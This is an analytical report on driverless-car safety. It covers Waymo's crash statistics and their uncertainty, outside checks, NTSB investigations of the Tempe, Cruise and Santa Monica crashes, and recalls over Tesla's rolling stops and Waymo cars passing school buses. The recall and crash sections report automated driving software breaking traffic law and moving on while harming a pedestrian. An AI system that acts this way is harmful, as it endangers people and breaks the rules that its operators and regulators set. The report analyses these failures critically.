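The cars' own driving may still contribute to crashes, for example if they brake too sharply for the driver behind to stop in time. Jang checked for this by looking at how often the car was stationary when hit, and found nothing unusual in rear-end crashes. This is a weak test, because a car that brakes sharply may still be moving when the vehicle behind hits it.

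### Three serious crashes where 58 were expected

The figure of 95% is based on only three Waymo crashes with serious injury or death. Waymo calculates that its cars had 55 fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94.82%. This implies 58 expected crashes and three actual ones. The results for each city give the same total, with two crashes in San Francisco, one in Phoenix and none in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta.

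A count of 3 could easily have been 1 or 6 by chance. The exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for its crash rates, treats crashes as independent random events. It gives a 95% interval of 0.62 to 8.77 crashes for the long-run average over this distance. If the true average were 8.77, a count of 3 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time, and a count of 3 or more would be equally rare if the average were 0.62. Dividing both limits by 58 gives about 1% and 15%, which is a reduction of between 85% and 99%.

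This interval accounts only for chance, not for errors in the benchmark. But the benchmark would have to be about six and a half times too high for even the upper end of the interval to match human drivers. Errors in counting Waymo's own crashes could matter more. If Waymo does not obtain a police report in time, it marks the crash as "unknown" instead of serious. Three additional serious crashes would double the count to 6 and reduce the improvement to 90%.

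The count also includes crashes the car could hardly have prevented. In July 2026, a driver in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian, swerved into the opposite lane and struck a Waymo car, according to Waymo's account in ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). If the police classed the woman's injury as serious, this would be the first such crash in Waymo's Los Angeles figures under its method.

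### How far a fleet must drive to say anything about deaths

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. If deaths occur at random at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of none in n miles is

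P(no deaths) = e^(−rn)

Suppose a fleet passes a test if it drives n miles without a death. For 95% confidence, a fleet that is only as good as human drivers must have no more than a 5% chance of passing. If human drivers cause r deaths per mile, that chance is e^(−rn), which falls to 0.05 when n = 3.00/r. The American rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death.

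Waymo's 271.3 million miles are just short of that, and at its recent pace of roughly 4 million miles a week the company would have passed the mark in early July 2026. But the arithmetic requires a record with no deaths, and press reports describe at least three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars:

- In San Francisco in January 2025, an empty Waymo was one of several vehicles in a pile-up that killed one person. NBC Bay Area reported that another vehicle had hit it from behind.
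- In Arizona later that year, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo and was thrown into the road.
- In Dallas in August 2026, an SUV struck a pedestrian and threw him against an empty Waymo that had slowed to about 5 mph, according to Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*.

The Los Angeles Times notes that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. The first two happened within the 271.3 million miles and are probably among the three serious crashes in the hub's count. The third happened after the cut-off, in a city that the figures don't cover.

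With two fatal crashes on the record, the required distance grows to 578 million miles. At the same rate, 6.3 deaths would be expected over that distance, and a count of 2 or fewer would have only a 5% chance. Over the distance Waymo has driven, human drivers would be expected to cause about three deaths at that rate, and two is far too close to three to show a difference. The benchmark is also a poor match because it counts deaths instead of vehicles in fatal crashes and includes rural roads and freeways.

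Counting only the fatal crashes that the driverless car caused leaves zero. The human benchmark would then have to include only the fatal crashes that the human driver caused. If that halved the benchmark rate, the distance the cars would need to drive without a death would double to 550 million miles. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough for a separate result on deaths, and reports deaths together with serious injuries.

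Both calculations count all 271.3 million miles as one driver's record, although Waymo has changed its software and hardware many times. The company replies that most of the miles are recent and that smaller groups would have less statistical power. That is true, but the total still can't show whether the latest version is a little worse than the one before.

### Insurance claims

Liability insurance claims indicate responsibility better than crash totals do, although a claim is not a finding of fault. People file these claims to seek payment from the other party for damage or injury, so the owner of a car that is hit while waiting at a red light will usually face no claim.

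The reinsurer Swiss Re led two studies of claims against Waymo. The first covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers from the same postcodes, and no bodily-injury claims. The second covered 25.3 million miles in four cities, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

| Human drivers compared | Fewer property-damage claims | Fewer bodily-injury claims |
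|---|---|---|
| All | 88% | 92% |
| Those in recent models (2018 to 2021) | 86% | 90% |

The figures in the second row imply that people in recent models had roughly 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers overall, so having newer cars explains little of Waymo's advantage. The studies are not fully independent, because Waymo staff collaborated on them.

### Checks by outsiders

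IIHS published the most thorough outside analysis in July 2026. Its researchers took the federal reports for 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates, and discarded cases in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road, or no real crash took place. Of the remaining 736 crashes, they kept the 22% that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They included every crash in which an airbag deployed, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene was not enough to qualify.

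Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. Injury crashes were 81% less common, which is close to Waymo's own result. Its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles rear-ended them 40% less often. The 40% reduction suggests that if sharp braking causes some crashes, other factors prevent more.

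These results depend on the coders' judgement. A rate 68% lower implies about 200 expected crashes. If the coders had wrongly rejected as many Waymo crashes as they accepted, the true number would be 128 instead of 64, and the reduction only 36%. Jang used a language model to apply similar criteria to the written descriptions alone in the federal reports from all operators. Among crashes for which the form named a police agency, the model rejected 46% because the description never mentioned the police. Coders who relied on the descriptions could make the same mistake.

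The results also varied between cities. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, where there were few crashes, the rate was 4% higher. Waymo's hub, however, shows a 90% reduction in injury crashes for San Francisco. Some of the gap between the two San Francisco figures must come from the different outcomes they measure, since most crashes reported to the police involve no injury. The share of minor human crashes that the police record may also differ between cities.

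An earlier paper, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024), compared driverless cars in San Francisco with people driving for Uber, a tougher standard than the average driver. Waymo had a lower crash rate than the Uber drivers over about a million miles. Cruise, a rival that General Motors has since closed, had a significantly higher one over about 750,000 miles. These distances are too short to show much about injuries, but the difference between the two companies shows that Waymo's record can't represent the whole industry's.

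### Objections to Waymo's figures

Waymo researchers wrote the main studies. Kris Kusano, who oversees the company's safety data research, was lead author on both the 7.1-million-mile and 56.7-million-mile papers. Waymo replies that the papers passed peer review and that anyone can download the data and rerun the calculations. NHTSA can also act against a company that reports inconsistently. These are good safeguards against a faulty method, but a reviewer can't tell whether a crash is missing from the reports. IIHS used the same reports and Waymo's own mileage, so it can't rule out missing crashes either.

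Sceptics told the Los Angeles Times that companies have an incentive to underreport or misclassify incidents. Jang offers some evidence that operators describe crashes favourably. In 26 cases, the damage recorded on the form showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. The language model, given only the operator's description, identified this in 7 of them. The operators had filled in the form correctly, so they worded their descriptions favourably but did not conceal what happened. An injury would be harder to hide, since the injured person can complain to the police or an insurer.

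Critics also complain that the benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, which makes it easier to beat. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on today's traffic, and that nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. The company does compare its cars with an attentive driver in simulation, where their advantage was much smaller.

Empty cars may account for part of the advantage, since a Waymo between trips has nobody inside to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the more severe crashes, someone was injured in 28% of those involving driverless cars, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the 28% to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

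This concerns the severity of crashes, not how often they happen, but it could affect the headline injury rate. By a rough calculation, if occupied cars would have had injuries in 44% of crashes instead of 28%, Waymo's injury rate would rise from 0.67 to about 1.04 per million miles, still 72% below the benchmark. Waymo points out, in what seems a strong reply, that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are also down by 82%.

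Empty trips also add traffic. Waymo argues that its service would have to increase total mileage by more than 80% before it caused more crashes overall, but this understates its case. Its cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, so they could drive more than five miles for each human mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

Waymo's published crash rates exclude freeways for both its cars and human drivers. This keeps the comparison fair, but it leaves out the freeway trips that Waymo began offering passengers in 2025. The company says it has too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison and plans to report them separately. The cars have also worked mostly in mild weather, so the figures provide little evidence of how they perform in snow. Matthew Raifman, who studies automated vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley,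 told the Los Angeles Times that the cars are likely quite a bit safer than human drivers in most conditions, but only within the places where they are allowed to operate today.

Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, is more sceptical, and argues that there are many better ways to prevent fatal crashes even if the technology proves less dangerous. Waymo responds that cities can pursue safer roads and driverless cars at the same time. On whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers, the evidence since January 2026 favours Waymo for injury crashes on city streets, but not yet for deaths, for freeways or for other companies.

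### Other companies' records

No other operator publishes its driverless mileage as Waymo does, according to IIHS. The federal order requires companies to report crashes but not miles.

| Operator | Crashes on record | Driverless mileage | Comparison with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 89 police-reportable, 2021 to 2024, of which 64 driverless | Published | Several, mostly favourable |
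| Cruise | 50 police-reportable, 2021 to 2024 | Early figures only | Worse than Uber drivers in San Francisco, on little driving |
| Zoox | 10 police-reportable, 2021 to 2024; 18 of any severity in California in 2026, to early October | Not published | None possible |
| Tesla | Cybercab in service only since September 2026 | Not published | None possible |

The crash rate of Amazon's Zoox can't be compared with Waymo's without knowing how many miles Zoox's cars drove. Their 18 crashes in California during 2026 would amount to a rate about three times Waymo's reported one if they had covered one million miles, but a lower rate than Waymo's if they had covered five million. The comparison would also have to separate out tests with a human driver on board.

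Tesla's service in Austin would need its own benchmark, one that leaves out human crashes late at night, when the service is closed and driving is more dangerous. The service closed at 10 p.m. until October 2026 and now runs until 11 p.m. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, explained that the company was still working on avoiding pets that are hard to see in the dark. Tesla's figures for its driver-assistance software don't measure how safe the driverless service is, because a person supervises those cars.

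Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run driverless taxis in Chinese cities, but there appears to be no public record of their crashes and miles that would allow the same analysis. The American order doesn't apply to driving in China. A company's claim of few accidents is of little use without a definition of an accident, the number of miles driven and a local benchmark.

Jang's method doesn't need the missing mileage because it compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. Across all operators, the share of crashes that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions used. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path also made up a smaller share, though that result relies on the language model's coding, which is harder to check. The mix can't show whether a company's cars crash too often, because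 a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix. Waymo was involved in 79% of the driverless crashes in the sample, so the results provide little evidence about other operators.

### What crash rates leave out

A car can drive dangerously or illegally for a long time without hitting anything, and crash rates don't count that behaviour. The Waymo that passed a stopped school bus, for example, did not add to the injury figures. In autumn 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard" because of how they had behaved. Some had entered a closed construction zone, and one had reportedly failed to comply with a police vehicle that was slowing traffic. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, in the Los Angeles Times, quotes Waymo's statement that the construction-zone incidents involved no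 injuries or collisions.

Injury crash rates leave out near misses for the same reason. Shortly after the ban, a Waymo stopped on railway tracks in San Diego as the barriers came down. Its two passengers got out, and the car then reversed through a barrier, according to Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*. The broken barrier might appear in the federal reports as minor damage. The event would not count as an injury crash because nobody was hurt, although a train could have made it far worse than most crashes that do.

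The comparison also leaves out harm that involves no contact with the driverless car. It counts a crash in which another vehicle hits a Waymo stopped in the road, but not one in which two other drivers collide while trying to get round the Waymo. If a Waymo delays an ambulance by three minutes and the patient's condition worsens, no crash database records the delay.

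## Investigations of three crashes

Crash rates show how often a fleet's cars hit something, but not why. Investigators can sometimes explain a single crash, because an automated car records what its sensors detect and how its software responds many times a second. Each of these three crashes involved a different trade-off: whether to brake for what may be a false alarm, whether to clear the lane after a collision, and how fast to drive past parked cars that could hide a child.

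### Tempe: a pedestrian with changing labels

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system (ADS), and a safety driver was at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the timeline.

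| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | None, not in the SUV's way |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
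| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the SUV's path |

When the radar first detected her, the SUV was about 107 metres away. It could have stopped in about 28 metres at the hardest braking its software allowed.

Each time the software changed its label for her, it discarded the record of where she had been. It needed at least two positions to work out which way something was moving, so after most changes it treated her as a new object standing still. When a label lasted long enough to build up some history, the software also considered how such objects usually move. Vehicles and bicycles usually travel along their lane, so it predicted that she would too, although she was walking across it.

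The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross, because Uber had not programmed it to expect people to cross away from crosswalks. It could predict such a crossing only from a pedestrian's measured movement, and only if the classification stayed the same.

At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around her to the right, as if she would stay still. By 1.2 seconds, she had walked too far for the car to pass her that way.

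### The one-second delay

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³ (a limit on jerk, which passengers feel as a lurch). In an emergency, it delayed its response for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and gave the safety driver a chance to take over. It didn't alert her when that second began.

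If the car could still avoid the collision within those limits, it would brake as hard as they allowed. If it couldn't, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, so it braked less when a collision was certain than when it was avoidable. A rule that measured the energy of an impact, as Censi and colleagues recommend, would have favoured hitting her at a lower speed.

In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the driver began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

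The NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the delay and the jerk limit each mattered. The SUV was about 22 metres from her when the emergency began. If it had started braking at once under Uber's jerk limit, it would have taken more than a second to reach the maximum permitted deceleration and would have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. If it had braked at once under the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph. Removing the delay would have helped much more if Uber had also raised the jerk limit.

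### False alarms and missed hazards

Uber told the investigators that it added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. Hard braking for no reason is unpleasant for passengers, and the vehicle behind may not stop in time. From September 2016 until the Tempe crash, Uber's cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB does not say whether needless braking caused any of them.

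An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as braking hard for nothing, and braking would prevent the collision. If p is the probability that the hazard is real, the car should brake whenever

p × 1,000 > (1 − p) × 1

This holds for any p above about 0.1%, so the car should brake even when a hazard is very unlikely. But if the software produces 5,000 false alarms for every real one, p is only 0.02%, and under the formula the car should carry on. It would then ignore the real hazard too. Observing for another second can show which alarms are real, but at 43 mph the car travels about 19 metres in that time.

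Better perception and slower driving make this conflict less severe, and Uber changed both before it resumed testing in December 2018. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber also removed the delay and let the car brake hard to soften a crash it couldn't avoid.

Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. At that speed, braking at 7 m/s² stops a car in about 9 metres. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. This is weak evidence of how the software would perform in other crashes, since Uber already knew which failures to fix.

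### The safety driver and the company

Uber's design relied on the safety driver to respond during the delay. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the SUV was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. Her last look down began six seconds before impact and lasted about five seconds.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking in time to prevent the crash. It named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors were Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs. The probable cause statement doesn't mention the changing labels or the delay, which appear in the more detailed findings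 and would matter even more in a car with nobody at the wheel.

Investigators also found that Uber had removed or neglected several other protections:

- It had cut the crew from two people to one in autumn 2017, partly so that it could run more test cars.
- It had cameras facing its drivers but rarely checked the recordings, although the checks it did make between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy.
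- It had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager.
- It switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the ADS was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes couldn't prioritise conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated its braking system in 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors. The SUV slowed enough for her to walk clear in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

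The NTSB links the driver's inattention to people's well-documented tendency to monitor an automated system less carefully when it rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times with the ADS driving, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The investigation established how the software failed on one of those trips, but not how often the software had mislabelled other pedestrians without hitting them, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

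### San Francisco: a person under the car

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the crash. Cruise (2024) published both reports in a filing to California's utilities regulator, with parts of Exponent's report blacked out.

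| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph. The Cruise car is travelling at 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer, from 19.1 mph |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again |
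| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet |

The Cruise car had tracked both the woman and the Nissan correctly until the Nissan hit her. Its planner checked whether either would enter the Cruise car's path, but not whether they might collide with each other. After the Nissan hit the woman, the Cruise car sped up by 1.5 mph before it began to brake.

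Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might have hit her even if it had responded to the first collision, but *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that the car had several possible ways to avoid her. Exponent's own figures seem to support this. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her completely by requesting the brakes 0.78 seconds before impact, and the Nissan had hit her more than two seconds before that.

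Exponent also found that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. It assumed that a human needs two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and just over one second to stop. The estimate is sensible for a human, but a computer can react much faster, so the finding doesn't show that the Cruise car had too little time.

### Stopping in place or pulling over

Cruise's software chose its response to a collision based partly on where it estimated the car had been hit. A frontal collision with the woman would have triggered an emergency stop. A side collision triggered a less drastic response, in which the car moved to the outermost lane and stopped.

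The software classified this collision as a side impact, which Exponent identifies as the root cause of the dragging. Just before impact, the lidar sensors used to locate the collision detected only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software didn't classify that position as a place to stop.

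A car should often clear the lane after a minor scrape, because a stationary car can block an ambulance and another vehicle may run into it. But pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car or in its way, and the software had no reliable information about that. Staying still would have prevented the dragging, even if the software had made the same errors about the side impact and the map.

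After a collision, Cruise's software responded to a pedestrian in the same way as to any other object that was not a vehicle. It needed the pedestrian's location, so better labelling would not have helped here, though it might have in Tempe.

There were other signs that something was wrong. One of the car's cameras had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time, but the software did not track them. The traction control system activated because her body was resisting the car's movement. The car finally stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others, not because it had detected someone underneath. Exponent says an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would have checked before driving on.

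*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* suggests that, after hitting a pedestrian, the car could have waited for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to move. The Cruise car stopped for only about 0.05 seconds, too briefly for anyone to look. According to Cruise's internal interview notes, one remote operator recalled seeing and hearing bumps, and another recalled that the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel couldn't interview either operator to check these accounts.

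Waiting even a minute would usually do little more than block a lane. It would be dangerous on a railway crossing or beside a fire, so a rule against moving would need exceptions. Applying the exceptions also depends on perception, but recognising a railway crossing from the car's map takes much less information than establishing that nobody is underneath the car.

According to Quinn Emanuel's report, this was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles. By the exact Poisson method, one injury in five million miles is consistent with a long-term rate anywhere from one per 0.9 million miles to one per 200 million.

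### What Cruise did not tell regulators

By the morning after the crash, Cruise's leaders knew that the car had dragged the woman. More than 100 employees knew this before the company briefed the San Francisco mayor's office, NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles that day. Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging in those meetings. They had planned to play a 45-second video that showed it, and expected officials to ask questions.

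Quinn Emanuel found that poor internet connections had probably stopped officials in three meetings from seeing the video clearly or in full. The Department of Motor Vehicles, which suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, maintained that it saw only part of the crash and learned about the dragging from another agency. A forensic review couldn't establish which video Cruise had shown the department.

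Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed its car for the first collision. They showed journalists a video that ended before the car hit the woman. Fortune (2024) reports that in early messages, Cruise told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting her.

Cruise's account differed between agencies. Its employees say they fully discussed the dragging with San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments, and sent NHTSA the complete video within hours of meeting with the agency. Smith (2024) notes that the company also mentioned the dragging in its 30-day written report to NHTSA.

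Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that anyone had set out to mislead them. Its criticisms are more convincing than its finding about intent, because its clients were Cruise and Cruise's owner, General Motors, and it did not interview any of the regulators. Smith also points out that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. Exponent relied on data that Cruise supplied. Koopman (2024) is a separate analysis based on the same two reports, so it can challenge their reasoning but adds no independent record of the crash.

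### Santa Monica: a child behind a parked car

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries, according to Santa Monica Lookout's *Details of Waymo Collision with Child Released* (2026). The Santa Monica Daily Press, citing the NTSB's preliminary findings of 3 March, reports that the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned into the next street, where the girl was crossing away from the intersection.

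Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026) quotes Waymo's account that the girl suddenly came out from behind a double-parked SUV, and that the car braked hard from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before it hit her. A car at 6 mph has about an eighth of the kinetic energy it has at 17 mph.

A human driver starting from the same speed and position might well have hit her harder. If the car braked at 8 m/s², it slowed from 17 to 6 mph in about 3.2 metres. A driver who began braking 0.2 seconds later would have hit her at about 13 mph, and one who began 0.4 seconds later at almost 17 mph. These delays are only illustrations, but a computer's faster reactions clearly help at such short range.

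That comparison takes the car's speed for granted. Under constant braking, the square of the speed falls in proportion to distance, so the highest speed from which the car could have stopped in the same space is

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 16 mph

On these rounded figures, a car travelling just over 1 mph slower would have stopped before reaching her if it had braked just as hard from the same point. Waymo's NIEON model can't show whether an attentive human would have been driving slower, because it uses the automated car's starting speed.

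There were strong reasons to slow down. NHTSA's notice opening its investigation (2026) lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, during normal drop-off hours. Even within the speed limit, a car can be going too fast if its view is blocked. *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (Santa Monica Next, 2026) reports that the NTSB's investigators found no evidence of speeding but were still examining how automated systems anticipate sudden movements by pedestrians.

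The safe speed depends on how close a hidden child might appear. Suppose a car reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s². If a child could step out 5 metres ahead, the car must be travelling at about 15 mph or less to stop in time. At 3 metres, the limit is about 11 mph. Driving 100 metres at 11 mph instead of 17 mph takes about seven seconds longer.

A seven-second delay is worth accepting outside a school at drop-off time. But many city streets have parked cars along most of their length, and a three-mile trip would take about 16 minutes at 11 mph, compared with 11 minutes at 17 mph. A planner that slowed this much beside every parked car would delay its passengers and the traffic behind them on almost every trip, so its designers have to decide which signs of hidden pedestrians justify the lower speed. Several of the clearest signs were present around the Santa Monica car.

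## Recalls over wrongly ranked priorities

A manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles has to tell NHTSA in a report what the defect is, how the company learned of it and what it will do about it. In a recall of driverless cars, the company usually updates the software remotely, sometimes weeks before it files the report. Several of these reports describe cars that prioritized the wrong factor on public roads, so they show some of the trade-offs that companies otherwise keep private.

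### A rolling stop that worked as designed

In October 2020, Tesla gave some users of Full Self-Driving (Beta), a driver-assistance feature, a setting called "rolling stop". It let the car drive without stopping through an all-way stop, an intersection where every driver must stop before entering. Tesla listed seven conditions for this in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). The owner had to switch the function on, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph. Visibility had to be sufficient, and every road into the intersection needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The car also had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the intersection. If any condition was not met, the car came to a complete stop.

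Tesla's designers had therefore chosen to put keeping the car moving above obeying the law, but only where they thought it was safe. If a car brakes and accelerates at 2 m/s², rolling through a stop sign at 5.6 mph saves only about 1.3 seconds compared with stopping and pulling away again.

The conditions were weak because they depended on what the car detected, which might not match what was there. If the cameras missed a cyclist, the software would treat the condition that no cyclists were nearby as met, and the car would keep rolling. A full stop gives the software more time to detect the cyclist, and gives the supervising driver and the cyclist more time to notice the mistake.

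Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues" and that the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued if the view was clear, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022). Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. It met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on 20 January to recall 53,822 cars and disable the rolling-stop function. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* calls the recall proactive, though the regulator seems to have had some influence, given the dates.

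Nothing had malfunctioned in the 15 months since the release. Tesla recalled the cars because the trade-off was a defect, though it had no evidence that the trade-off had hurt anyone.

### School buses and the rule against getting in the way

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a bus, then drove on while the signals were still active.

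Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its ADS to avoid impeding priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. But a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the ADS predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was impeding that bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to get out of the way.

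An invented example shows how this can happen without any change to the rules. Suppose a planner ranks "do not impede a bus" above "stay stopped", and the first rule applies whenever the bus is more than 50% likely to want to move. The old predictor gives a bus with flashing lights a 5% chance of wanting to move, so the first rule never applies and the car stays put. The new predictor makes it 60%, and the car drives off. The ranking was wrong all along but had no effect until the prediction changed. (Waymo has not disclosed whether its planner uses a ranked list, weights or a trained network here.)

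| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The August release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | First known case: a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then drives on before the stop arm retracts |
| 25 September to 14 November | Waymo receives 12 citations that it links to this behaviour |
| October | Waymo's engineers study a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation |
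| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee approves an urgent fix |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 units |

Waymo found the first case through its own monitoring, without a citation, and approved a fix less than six weeks later. That is fairly quick, but the company kept its cars on the road in the meantime.

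In the Atlanta case that led to the federal evaluation, the car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus and along its left side. NHTSA noted that students were getting off nearby when the car passed the extended crossing arm, which keeps children from walking too close to the front of the bus.

Austin's school district had recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses by late November. In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car and was still in the road, according to the district's letter in Government Technology. The district asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when children board and leave buses until it could guarantee that its cars would comply. Waymo refused, the district told CBS News for *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). A pause would have removed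 the conflict but meant fewer rides, so Waymo's managers were making a trade-off, as its software does.

The district wrote that five of its 19 cases came after Waymo had assured it of a fix, according to The Robot Report. Some of the cars involved may not have received the fix yet, because installation wasn't finished until 17 November. By 1 December, however, the district had counted a 20th citation.

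These totals are higher than the 12 in Waymo's filing, even before adding six cases Atlanta's schools reported. Waymo counted only the citations it traced to the conflict with priority vehicles, so some of the other cars may have passed buses for different reasons, which a new ranking would not fix. Waymo also included unspecified improvements around school buses in the same update.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

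One later case had a different cause. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what happened next, partly from video.

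Three human drivers passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth human driver passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the driver behind it followed. None of the six vehicles that passed the bus crashed.

The car had stopped correctly, and the question was the right one. The December remedy ranked staying stopped for a school bus above not impeding other vehicles. That ranking could not help here, because a rule about school buses with active signals has no effect once a person has told the car that there isn't one.

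Waymo could require stronger evidence before a car leaves a suspected school bus than before it stops for one, for example by having a second agent confirm a "No". That default might have kept the car stopped until the bus retracted its stop arms. The car had no passenger, so waiting would mainly have delayed the driver behind. The same rule would sometimes hold up traffic behind a broken-down bus. The NTSB's account is preliminary and does not explain why the agent answered wrongly or what the car's own cameras had detected.

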